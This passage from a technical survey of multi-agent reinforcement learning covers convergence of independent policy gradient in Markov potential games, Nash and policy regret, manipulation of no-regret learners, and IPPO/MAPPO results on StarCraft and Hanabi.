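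A joint policy that maximises the potential function $\Phi$ is a Nash equilibrium, because any profitable deviation would raise $\Phi$ further. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) prove in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

### Climbing the potential

With independent policy gradient, each player takes a step along the gradient of its own expected reward, then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities:

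$$\pi_i^{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_i^k+\eta\,\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i^{\pi^k}\big).$$

In a Markov potential game, $V_i$ and $\Phi$ differ only by a term that doesn't depend on player $i$'s policy, so they have the same gradient with respect to that policy. If each player performs gradient ascent on its own value, the players together therefore perform gradient ascent on $\Phi$, without knowing $\Phi$.

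If the drivers go with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then $\Phi=\tfrac14(p+q)-pq$, and its slope in $p$ is $\tfrac14-q$. Starting from $p=0.3$ and $q=0.2$, $p$ rises because $q$ is below 1/4, and $q$ falls because $p$ is above 1/4. Driver 1 ends up always going and driver 2 always stopping.

The steps have to be small because everyone moves at once. Suppose both drivers start by always stopping, and each changes their probability of going by four times the slope. Both jump to always going, then back to always stopping, and keep alternating forever. For $m$ players with up to $A$ actions each, Leonardos and colleagues use the step size $(1-\gamma)^3/(2m\gamma A)$, which ensures that $\Phi$ never falls.

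Gradient ascent stops where no small change helps. For most functions, this doesn't rule out a large change that would help, but here it does. The identity that splits regret by state and step shows why. If some other policy would earn player $i$ more, then in at least one state some action must be worth more than the player's current mixture. Shifting a little probability to that action helps immediately, as long as play reaches the state. In quantitative form, this property is called gradient domination:

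$$\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}\le\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\pi_i'}\big\langle\pi_i'-\pi_i,\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i^{\pi}\big\rangle .$$

$D$ is the largest ratio, over all states and policies, of the discounted frequency with which play visits a state to the probability that play starts there. The bound is useful only if play can start in every state. At every stationary point of $\Phi$, the right-hand side is zero for every player, so nobody can gain by deviating and the point is a Nash equilibrium.

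The weights that made local regret misleading also appear in $D$. They are less harmful here because the inequality compares two policies while holding the opponents fixed, so the proof does not sum weights that change between episodes.

With exact gradients, one of the first

$$\frac{16\,m\gamma D^2SA\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2}$$

joint policies is an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium, where $\Phi_{\max}$ is the range of the potential. For two players with a shared reward, two actions each, ten equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.9$, $D$ is at most 10 and the formula gives about six trillion updates for $\epsilon=0.1$.

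The factor $S$ comes partly from states that play rarely reaches. The gradient at a state is proportional to how often play visits it, so players learn 500 times more slowly at a state with frequency 0.001 than at one with frequency 0.5. In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) remove the visit frequency from the update, so each player steps directly along its $Q$-values in every state. The number of updates is still of order $1/\epsilon^2$ but no longer depends explicitly on $S$.

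Ding and colleagues also prove that the optimistic gradient method that converges in zero-sum Markov games still converges when all players share one reward. Players can therefore use it without knowing which of these two kinds of game they are in.

### Learning from samples

Without exact gradients, a player can estimate its gradient from one trajectory by multiplying the total reward by the sum of the gradients of $\ln\pi_i(a\mid s)$ along the trajectory. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy for rare actions, so Leonardos and colleagues have every player choose an action uniformly at random with probability $\epsilon^2$. After on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ updates, at least one of the joint policies used is an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium in expectation, but the theorem doesn't identify which one. For very large state spaces, Ding and colleagues replace the tables with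 linear functions and need on the order of $1/\epsilon^5$ samples.

Song and colleagues do better by letting the players take turns. In each round:

1. All players run the current joint policy for a while to estimate what each of them earns.
2. Each player in turn learns a near-best reply with a single-agent algorithm, while the others keep their policies fixed.
3. The player with the largest estimated gain adopts its new policy, or everyone stops if no gain exceeds $\epsilon/2$.

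Each adopted change raises $\Phi$ by at least $\epsilon/4$, so there are at most $4\Phi_{\max}/\epsilon$ rounds. The total number of episodes is of order

$$\frac{\Phi_{\max}H^3S\sum_iA_i}{\epsilon^3}+\frac{\Phi_{\max}H^3S^2\sum_iA_i}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms. For ten players with a shared reward, ten actions each, ten states and ten steps, this is about 20 billion episodes for $\epsilon=0.1$. V-learning needs about one billion to reach the weaker goal of a CCE, and the best method for a Nash equilibrium in a general game needs about $10^{18}$. The single-agent algorithm explores by itself, so the bound doesn't contain $D$.

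The players do have to take turns and compare gains, however, so they are not independent learners.

| | Who changes policy | What each player needs | Cost of halving the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues, exact | Everyone at once | Its exact gradient | 4 times as many updates |
| Ding and colleagues, exact | Everyone at once | Its exact $Q$-values | 4 times as many updates |
| Leonardos and colleagues, sampled | Everyone at once | Its own trajectory | 64 times as many updates |
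| Ding and colleagues, sampled | Everyone at once | Its own samples, and features of each state and action | 32 times as many samples |
| Song and colleagues | One player per round | Its own trajectory, and the others' gains | 8 times as many episodes |

### A potential in every state is not enough

A Markov game can have a potential in every state without being a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two players and two states. Player 1 earns a fixed reward in state 0 and nothing in state 1, and player 2 earns the reverse. Actions don't affect the current reward, so each state trivially has a potential. But the game changes state if the players' actions differ and stays in the same state if they match. In state 0, player 1 therefore wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, as in matching pennies. The game has no equilibrium without randomisation, and every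 Markov potential game has one.

Conversely, a whole game can have a potential even if its first state is purely competitive. This can happen when two players' rewards in the first state always add up to a constant, and at the next step each player receives the other's earlier reward, scaled up to cancel the discounting. Both players then earn the same discounted total over the two steps.

If actions don't affect the transitions, the whole game has a potential whenever the game in each state has one. For example, if the drivers face a dry road on some days and an icy one on others, with different payoffs, the discounted sum of the daily potentials is a potential for the whole game.

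When actions do affect transitions, policy gradient can still work in practice. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight players who choose among four locations. Each location gives its players a higher individual reward the more of them choose it. If more than four choose the same location, the game moves to a "distancing" state with much lower rewards, and it moves back only when no location holds more than two. In all ten runs, the players learned to split four and four between the two best locations, and to spread out evenly in the distancing state. The step size was 0.0001, about 6,000 times what the theorem allows. Runs with a step size ten times larger did not converge consistently.

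### Nash regret

Ding and colleagues measure performance during learning by the Nash regret, which is the average over time of the largest gain any player could have had by deviating alone:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_i\Big(\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}^k}-V_i^{\pi^k}\Big).$$

Nash regret compares a player's reward with that of a best reply chosen afresh in each episode, whereas Nash-value regret compares it with the value of the game. When two players cycle through the six pairs of rock-paper-scissors moves that don't tie, neither has any external regret, but the loser of each round could have gained 2 by switching moves, so the Nash regret is 2 per round.

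If the Nash regret is at most 0.1, at least one of the policies is a 0.1-approximate Nash equilibrium, and at least half are 0.2-approximate. Each player's average external regret is also at most 0.1, even against deviations with memory, because no fixed policy can do better than a best response chosen separately for each episode. The players can therefore achieve the low regret that Foster and colleagues proved intractable in general games.

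### When the potential is only approximate

Few real games have an exact potential. In a Markov $\alpha$-potential game, a player's gain from deviating and the change in the potential $\Phi$ may differ by up to $\alpha$. With rewards between 0 and 1, every discounted game meets this definition for $\alpha=1/(1-\gamma)$, so the definition is informative only when $\alpha$ is small.

In September 2026, Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, bounded the Nash regret of players who update after every single step, without episodes or pauses. When play reaches state $s$, each player does the following:

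1. It draws an action $a'$ from its current strategy and receives a sample $g$ that reflects how good the action was.
2. It estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the player's current mixture, as $g\,\big(\mathbb 1\{a=a'\}/\pi_i(a\mid s)-1\big)$. If the action had probability 0.2 and $g=0.5$, the estimate is 2 for that action and −0.5 for all others.
3. It mixes the new estimates into a running average $\hat r(s,\cdot)$.
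4. It updates its strategy in $s$ as Hedge would, but with a floor under every probability:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\leftarrow\max\Big\{\frac{\zeta}{A_i},\ \lambda\,\pi_i(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\hat r(s,a)/(1-\gamma)}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The sample $g$ has to reflect future rewards as well as the current one. Etesami assumes such samples are available for general games, with an average error of at most $b$, and constructs them from the players' own payoffs for a class of congestion games.

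With high probability, the Nash regret after $T$ steps is at most of order

$$C_1\Big(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)T}+\alpha\Big)^{2/15}+C_2\,b^{2/3}+\frac{\ell(1+\ell)}{1-\gamma},\qquad \ell=\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

up to logarithms. Here $\delta$ is the most that one player's action can change the probabilities of the next state. The theorem also requires that play reaches every state regularly while all players respect the floor.

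The factor $C_1$ is of order $(\sqrt m\,A+m(1+\ell)\sqrt A)/(1-\gamma)$, times a factor for how long it takes to reach every state. The bound therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of players, but halving its first term takes about 180 times as many steps. With ten players, ten actions each and $\gamma=0.9$, the first term falls below 10, the most a player can earn, only after about $3\times10^{14}$ steps, even ignoring constants and the time to reach every state. It also requires $\alpha$ to be below about $3\times10^{-14}$.

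If players hold their policies fixed while they collect a batch of samples from every state, the rate improves to $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ now counts batches. Because the batches get longer, this is about $N^{-1/6}$ after $N$ steps.

Etesami's bounds don't contain the ratio $D$, which can be as large as the number of states, but their last term can be large. If a single player can decide the next state, then $\delta=1$, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the term is 900, while the most anyone can earn is 10. The bound is then trivial even if the potential is exact. It is informative only when each player has little influence on the state.

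Congestion games with many users are the natural application. Each resource, such as a machine in a data centre, has its own state, and its reward per user and its next state depend on how many players choose it. Robert Rosenthal showed that the game within a single state has an exact potential. Suppose a machine gives each user a reward of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3 when it has one, two or three users. With three users, it contributes $0.9+0.6+0.3=1.8$ to the potential. If one leaves, the contribution falls by 0.3, which is the reward that player gives up.

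Over time the match is only approximate, because a player who moves also changes the machines' future states. If one extra user changes a machine's next-state probabilities by at most $\delta_0$, and each player uses at most $q$ machines, Etesami proves that $\alpha$ is at most $4mq\gamma\delta_0/(1-\gamma)^2$, however many states there are. With ten players, one machine each and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is $3600\,\delta_0$, which is below 1 only if an extra user shifts the probabilities by less than 0.03 percentage points. The potential in these games is a discounted sum of per-state potentials. If players estimate advantages with respect to that sum, the error from the approximate potential is $\alpha$, without the power of 2/15 or the factor $C_1$.

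### The equilibrium may be a poor one

These theorems promise some Nash equilibrium, which need not be a good one. Claus and Boutilier showed how players with identical rewards can miss the best outcome in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). In their climbing game, both players receive the reward in the table:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
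|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game has two equilibria without randomisation, (A, A) with reward 11 and (B, B) with reward 7. Independent gradient ascent from uniform strategies ends at (B, B). At the start, player 1 earns −6.3 on average from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, and player 2's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so both players shift towards C. Once player 2 mostly plays C, player 1 does better with B, which earns 6, than with C, which earns 5. Once player 1 mostly plays B, player 2 also switches to B, and the players stay there.

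Exploration can also drive players away from A after they have found it. Suppose player 1 favours A but makes 60% of its choices at random. Player 2 then earns an average of 0.6 from A and 2.2 from C, so it leaves A, even though player 1 favours the right action. This happens whenever player 1 explores more than about 52% of the time. Below that, (A, A) is stable, but learners usually explore most at the start, before they have settled on an action.

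Getting from (B, B) to (A, A) is even harder. If each player tries A in 1% of rounds, both try it together in about 1 round in 10,000, and one tries it alone in about 200. Each player's average reward from A is then about −29.6, so both have a strong reason to stop trying it.

At (B, B) neither player can gain by deviating, so the Nash regret is zero even though both earn 4 less than they could. Taking turns, as Song and colleagues propose, doesn't remove the problem. If the players start from a specific pair of actions and the player who would gain more by switching always moves, five of the nine starting pairs lead to a payoff of 11 and the other four lead to 7.

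The drivers can also get stuck if both start with the same probability of going. Exact gradient ascent then keeps their probabilities identical, and both end up going with probability 1/4. This is a Nash equilibrium in which each earns 3/4, whereas if one went and the other stopped, the one going would earn 1 and the other 3/4. Any small difference between their probabilities grows, so sampling noise would normally break the symmetry. In some one-state potential games, most starting points provably lead to an equilibrium without randomisation. Leonardos and colleagues leave open whether this extends to Markov potential games, and how much worse the worst equilibrium can be than the best joint policy.

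## What does low regret leave out when other players react?

Every learner so far has treated the other players as part of the environment. External regret rests on the same assumption, because it compares a player's reward with what another policy would have earned against the policies the others actually used. This comparison includes the others' responses to events within an episode, since their policies specify those responses, but it leaves out any different policies they would have chosen in later episodes if the player had used that other policy.

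### Tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose each episode is one round and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first episode and then copying the learner's previous action.

If a learner always defects, the opponent cooperates once and then always defects, so the learner earns 5 once and 1 in every later episode. No fixed action earns more against that sequence, so the learner has no external regret. If the learner always cooperates, the opponent does too, and the learner earns 3 per episode. Defecting against that sequence would have earned 5, so the learner's regret is 2 per episode. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* uses this example to argue that minimising short-term regret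 can be a bad idea.

The problem affects every low-regret learner. Defecting beats cooperating by at least 1 whatever the opponent does, so each time the learner cooperates, its regret grows by at least 1. With payoffs up to 5, Hedge's regret bound for 10,000 rounds is about 294, so Hedge cooperates fewer than 300 times on average. It therefore earns at most 1.09 per round against tit-for-tat.

The result changes if episodes last ten rounds and the opponent starts afresh in each one. Tit-for-tat is then a single history-dependent policy, and external regret reflects its reactions. Always defecting earns 14 per episode and always cooperating earns 30. The best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, which earns 32. The defector's regret is now 18 per episode and the cooperator's is 2.

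### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that external regret describes an impossible situation when opponents adapt, because it evaluates alternative actions as if the opponent were still responding to the actions the learner actually played. A learner could even keep its regret low by provoking the opponent into a response that makes every action equally bad.

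Their alternative, policy regret, compares the learner with a fixed policy that it would have used from the start, with the opponent reacting to that policy. Let $f_k$ be the rule that gives the others' policies in episode $k$ as a function of player $i$'s policies up to then. In Markov games the definition is

$$\mathrm{PolicyReg}_i(K)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V_i^{\pi\times f_k(\pi,\dots,\pi)}-V_i^{\pi^k\times f_k(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^k)}\Big).$$

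Against tit-for-tat, always defecting has a policy regret of about 2 per episode, and always cooperating has none. If the other players ignore what the learner did in the past, policy regret and external regret are equal.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose a learner's first action is Heads with probability at least one half. The opponent can make the learner earn 0 in every later round if that action was Heads and 1 if it was Tails, whatever the learner does after the first round. The learner's expected policy regret is then about $K/2$ or more, although its external regret is zero.

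Low policy regret is possible if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last $M$ actions. The learner divides the run into batches of $\tau$ rounds, repeats one action throughout each batch, and gives a bandit algorithm the batch's average reward. Only the first $M$ rounds of a batch can still reflect the previous action. If the bandit algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy regret against fixed actions is at most

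$$\tau R(K/\tau)+\frac{KM}{\tau}+\tau .$$

With Exp3 and the best $\tau$, this bound grows as $K^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds against tit-for-tat, batches of 113 rounds give a bound of 0.13 points per round, so the learner earns at least 2.87 points per round on average. A later lower bound shows that $K^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate under bandit feedback.

Low policy regret doesn't imply low external regret, as the cooperator example shows. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) studied how the two relate when the opponent is also a player in the game. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) object that the 2018 paper's guarantees require opponents who barely respond to recent actions, which rules out tit-for-tat.

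Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues measure regret against a comparison policy that can also react to the past, so tit-for-tat can be a benchmark as well as an opponent. They treat the last few rounds of a repeated game as the state of a Markov game. With two players, two actions each and a memory of three rounds, there are 64 states. Experiments in which trained agents have learned to collude also include recent actions in the state. Liu and colleagues prove that low regret in this sense is impossible unless the comparison policy changes slowly and all players gradually forget the past. A strict limit on memory isn't enough, because a player can use its own actions to carry older information past the limit.

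One of their algorithms achieves low regret if the opponents also change slowly and every player plays each action with at least some minimum probability. Exact tit-for-tat fails the last condition, but tit-for-tat with occasional copying mistakes meets it.

### Policy regret in Markov games

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies a learner who sees the opponent's actions. The opponent may choose its policy for an episode after seeing the learner's policy. If its response rule can change between episodes, the opponent can also ignore the learner, so policy regret is at least as hard to control as external regret and can be exponential in $H$.

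The difficulty remains even when the opponent's response rule is fixed. An opponent that reacts only to the learner's current policy can reward one policy and punish all the others, so the learner can't infer from trying one policy how the opponent will respond to the next. In a game with 10 states, 10 steps and 2 actions, the learner may have to try a large share of $2^{100}$ policies. Seeing the opponent's policy after each episode doesn't help, because the learner still doesn't know how the opponent would have responded to policies it hasn't tried.

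Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent, meaning that if two of the learner's policies agree in some state at some step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. The learner then has to learn only one response for each combination of state, step and action. If the opponent reacts only to the current policy, their algorithm has policy regret of order

$$\sqrt{H^5SA_1^2A_2K},$$

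up to logarithms and a term that hardly grows with $K$. In the same game, with two actions for the opponent, this is about 0.3 per episode after 100 million episodes. The algorithm has to search through all $2^{100}$ policies, though, so it is far too slow to run.

If the opponent remembers several earlier policies, the learner loses a few episodes after each policy change while the opponent adjusts. A second algorithm therefore changes policy rarely. Its regret still grows as $\sqrt K$, but the bound gets worse if some state-action pair can be reached only with small probability.

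Nguyen-Tang and Arora's argument that a self-interested opponent would naturally be consistent seems doubtful when the opponent plans ahead. Suppose the opponent's first action leads either to state $x$, where the learner's next action decides whether the opponent earns 1 or 0, or to state $y$, where the opponent earns 1/2. The opponent's best first action depends on what the learner will do in $x$, even if the learner's first action never changes, so the opponent is not consistent.

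*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the $\sqrt K$ rate to games in which the players see only imperfect signals of the state, and proves a lower bound that also grows as $\sqrt K$. In epoch $e$, the algorithm keeps one policy for up to $2^e$ episodes, and ends the epoch early if the data contradict its model of the opponent. The opponent's behaviour only has to vary smoothly with the learner's, and its memory may fade gradually. But the smoothness condition concerns the learner's likely action at the current step, so it also excludes the opponent in the example with $x$ and $y$.

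A player with low external regret in a matrix game earns at least about the minimax value on average, even against opponents who react. In the prisoner's dilemma, that value is only 1.

### Equilibria made of bad actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other choice earns more whatever the other players do. A CCE can consist entirely of such actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give an example in which two players want to choose the same letter, and each letter also has an inferior copy that costs a little to play. With a cost of 0.2, the row player's rewards are as follows, and the column player's are symmetric:

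| | A | A⁻ | B | B⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A⁻** | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B⁻** | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose a coin decides whether both players choose A⁻ or both choose B⁻. Each earns 0.8. A player who commits to A in advance matches the other's letter half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Neither player can gain by committing to a fixed action, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), even though A always earns more than A⁻. The example works for any penalty up to 1/2 for choosing A⁻ or B⁻.

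Low-regret algorithms can produce this outcome. Suppose each player alternates between A⁻ and B⁻, and switches permanently to Hedge if its regret ever exceeds 1. This algorithm has low regret against any opponent, but two players who both use it play dominated actions forever. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that players can behave this way in well-studied classes of games, including congestion games with linear delays, while play approaches a CCE at the fast rate $1/K$.

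Ordinary algorithms do move away from dominated actions. Under Hedge, the odds of playing A rather than A⁻ grow by a factor of $e^{0.2\eta}$ per round, so with $\eta=0.03$, A is about 400 times as likely as A⁻ after 1,000 rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that dominated actions disappear from the average play of a broad family of algorithms, such as Blackwell's rule, that choose only actions with positive regret.

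It takes longer to eliminate actions that become dominated only after other players have dropped theirs. *Uncoupled Bandit Learning towards Rationalizability* (2021) proves that this is difficult for players who see only noisy rewards of their own actions. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) gives an algorithm that finds an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE without such actions from a number of samples of order

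$$\frac{LmA}{\Delta^2}+\frac{mA}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms, where $L$ is the number of rounds of elimination and $\Delta$ is the margin by which actions are dominated. With ten players, ten actions each, ten rounds of elimination and both tolerances at 0.1, this is about 110,000 samples.

A correlated equilibrium rules out strictly dominated actions, because a player told to play one would do better by switching. But low swap regret doesn't guarantee that play settles down. Piliouras and colleagues construct six-player games with two actions per player in which play under a continuous-time version of Hedge is chaotic from certain symmetric starting points, even though average swap regret falls as $1/t$.

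### How well do the players do together?

Two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma earn 2 between them, when they could have earned 6. Low external regret leads there because mutual defection is the game's only CCE. For some games, however, theorists can limit how bad any CCE is. Let $W(\mathbf a)$ be the players' total reward. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for all joint actions $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf a^*$,

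$$\sum_i r_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\ge\lambda W(\mathbf a^*)-\mu W(\mathbf a).$$

Let $\mathbf a^*$ be the best joint action. In a CCE, each player earns at least what it would by committing to $a_i^*$, and adding up these inequalities gives an average total payoff of at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ times the best possible. The players need only low external regret to get this guarantee. In congestion games where delay on each road grows linearly with traffic, the corresponding bound on total delay is 5/2 times the minimum.

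Piliouras and colleagues criticise such ratios because they depend on features of the payoffs that don't affect behaviour. Suppose two drivers each choose between two routes. If they share a route, each is delayed by $w+1$. If they take different routes, each is delayed by 1 when driver 1 takes the first route and by $w$ when driver 1 takes the second. Both ways of taking different routes are Nash equilibria, but their total delays differ by a factor of $w$, which can be arbitrarily large. Linear delay formulas can produce this game if their constant terms may be negative, even though every delay that occurs is positive. The 5/2 guarantee excludes negative constants.

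Step size also matters. In one family of large networks where delays grow as the $p$-th power of traffic, learners who take large steps can oscillate forever, and their average delay is $2^p$ times the minimum.

### Opponents who plan around the learner

An opponent who knows that the learner minimises regret can exploit this. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, call this opponent the optimizer and compare its reward with the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the learner choose a best reply. If none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, the optimizer can earn almost the Stackelberg value against any low-regret learner by playing a suitable strategy repeatedly. At the crossing, for example, a driver who always goes teaches the other to always stop, and earns 1 while the other earns 3/4.

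Against some learners the optimizer can earn more than the Stackelberg value. This example is a version of theirs with fixed numbers, where each cell lists the optimizer's reward and then the learner's:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it announces that it will play Bottom with probability above one half, the learner prefers Mid, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

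Suppose the optimizer plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. Over the first half, always playing Left would have earned the learner 500, Mid −5,000 and Right 0. In the second half, Left loses its lead within 500 rounds, while Mid needs all 5,000 to catch up with Right. Between those two points, the learner plays Right and the optimizer collects 2 per round. Against Hedge with its usual step size, the optimizer averages about 0.79 per round over the whole run.

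The learner's external regret is only about 30, since no fixed action would have earned more than 0. Its swap regret is about 4,000, because replacing Right with Mid would have gained 1 in nearly every round of the second half.

The trick works on any learner that rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. These learners, which Deng and colleagues call mean-based, include Hedge and Exp3. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes why the trick fails against a low-swap-regret learner. Such a learner keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played Right, and in those rounds Mid looks better than Right almost at once.

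Deng and colleagues prove that low swap regret protects the learner in every two-player matrix game:

1. Group the rounds by the learner's action, and average the optimizer's play within each group.
2. Since the learner has low swap regret, its action in each group is nearly a best reply to that average, apart from groups that contain few rounds.
3. The optimizer could have announced the average as its strategy, so its reward in the group is at most about the Stackelberg value.

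Low external regret is enough to protect a learner with only two actions, because it then implies low swap regret. It is also enough in zero-sum games, where the learner's guaranteed minimax value limits what the optimizer can take. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that computing the best way to exploit a mean-based learner is NP-hard. This is weak protection, because the optimizer in the example needed no such computation.

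### Manipulation beyond two-player matrix games

With several learners, protection must also account for how they affect one another. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) sets a stricter target than low swap regret for each learner separately. The outcome should be a mixture of cases in which the optimizer plays a fixed strategy and the learners play a Nash equilibrium among themselves.

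In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues define "profile swap regret" for games with several moves or private information, such as poker. They prove that a learner is safe from manipulation exactly when its profile swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Matrix games are a special case of Markov games, so the halfway switch works in Markov games too. The defence, low swap regret, is harder to carry over. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, and no algorithm can keep external regret low against every opponent in a Markov game unless the number of episodes is exponential in $H$. Erez and colleagues' swap-regret algorithm works when all players use it, which a strategic opponent won't do. The learner can still secure the value $V^\star$ by keeping its Nash-value regret low.

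Recent work on sequential games has mostly studied a mediator who influences learners through payments. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) considers a mediator who adds incentives to the rewards of a Markov game and must work out, within a single run, how the agents learn. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) study games with private information in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. Their mediator can also make recommendations, but doesn't know the players' payoffs and sees only the final outcome of each play. Their method steers the players towards the mediator's preferred correlated equilibrium, with an average payment of order $T^{-1/8}$ after $T$ rounds. The average payment therefore tends to zero, but halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

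## What do experiments with independent learners show?

Most experiments use settings where few of the theorems apply. Neural networks replace the tables, players see only part of the state, and games can be long. The learners seldom have a regret bound, and experimenters usually measure win rates, prices or exploitability instead of regret.

### Teams with a shared reward

The standard learner is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of policy gradient. One neural network turns an agent's observations into action probabilities, and a second, the critic, predicts future reward. After a batch of play, PPO raises the probability of actions that did better than the critic predicted, but it clips the change. With the usual clipping parameter of 0.2, raising an action's probability from 0.10 to beyond 0.12 brings no further benefit in that update. An entropy bonus, like the one in regularised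 Hedge, rewards randomising. PPO has no regret guarantee, so agents that each run it are independent learners but not regret minimisers.

Around 2020 most researchers trained teams centrally, with algorithms that learn from the whole state of the game. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta et al., 2020) tests independent PPO (IPPO) on 16 of the benchmark's maps. On each map a team of units, with one agent per unit, fights units controlled by the game's built-in AI at its hardest setting. Every agent receives the same team reward and sees only its own surroundings. But the agents share one set of network weights and so pool their data, which fully decentralised learners could not do.

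IPPO beat QMIX, a leading centralised method, on three difficult maps, and was generally better and more stable than independent Q-learning. It also beat the published results of MAPPO, which is PPO with a critic that sees the whole state. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, then compared the methods on 23 maps and gave QMIX a parameter search as large as the one for PPO. The median win rates on the three difficult maps, in per cent, were:

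| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 | QMIX, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 84 |
| 6h vs 8z | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 | 9 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 | 83 |

MAPPO's win rate on one map rose from 0% to 100% within a few months, so the 2020 gap probably had more to do with implementation than with the information given to the critic. In the later study, IPPO was far behind MAPPO on only one map, a battle of 27 units against 30, where IPPO won 70% of the time and MAPPO won 94%. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for IPPO on 6h vs 8z.

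IPPO seems to need clipping to learn alongside teammates whose policies keep changing. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the clipping, performance collapsed on all six maps they tried. Slow policy change, which Erez and colleagues need for their sublinear regret result, does not fully explain this, because lowering the learning rate also slows change but did not restore performance. Clipping must do something more specific, perhaps blocking the occasional disastrous update.

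A shared reward also makes these games easier for independent gradient methods, as in potential games, although the proofs assume that players see the state. The methods can still converge to a poor equilibrium, as in the climbing game. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO can in principle do this too, but concluded that the StarCraft maps do not seem to cause it.

Independent learners do less well in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. A hint is useful only if the partner has learned what it means. Yu and colleagues report that with two players IPPO averaged 24.0 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.9. With three players the scores were 23.3 and 23.8, with four 22.5 and 23.6, and with five 20.8 and 23.0.

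Inventing a signal from nothing is harder still. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) includes the card game Kemps, where a player who has completed a hand must signal this to a partner without the opposing team noticing. After training on 10 million samples, PPO and a Q-learning method, each combined with fictitious self-play (explained below), failed to break even against an opponent trained on half as many, and many games ran out of time.

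### Games between opponents

In theory, PPO should do poorly in two-player zero-sum games, because unregularised policy-gradient methods tend to cycle. Researchers therefore built neural versions of three other methods. Fictitious play trains a best reply to the average of all past policies. Double oracle trains a best reply to an equilibrium among past policies. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) runs a regret minimiser in every situation a player can distinguish.

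Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that earlier researchers had dismissed PPO because they tuned it badly. They started from magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy-gradient method that is close to Hedge with an entropy bonus and had done well in such games. Like MMD's updates, PPO's raise expected reward, favour randomness and limit the size of the step.

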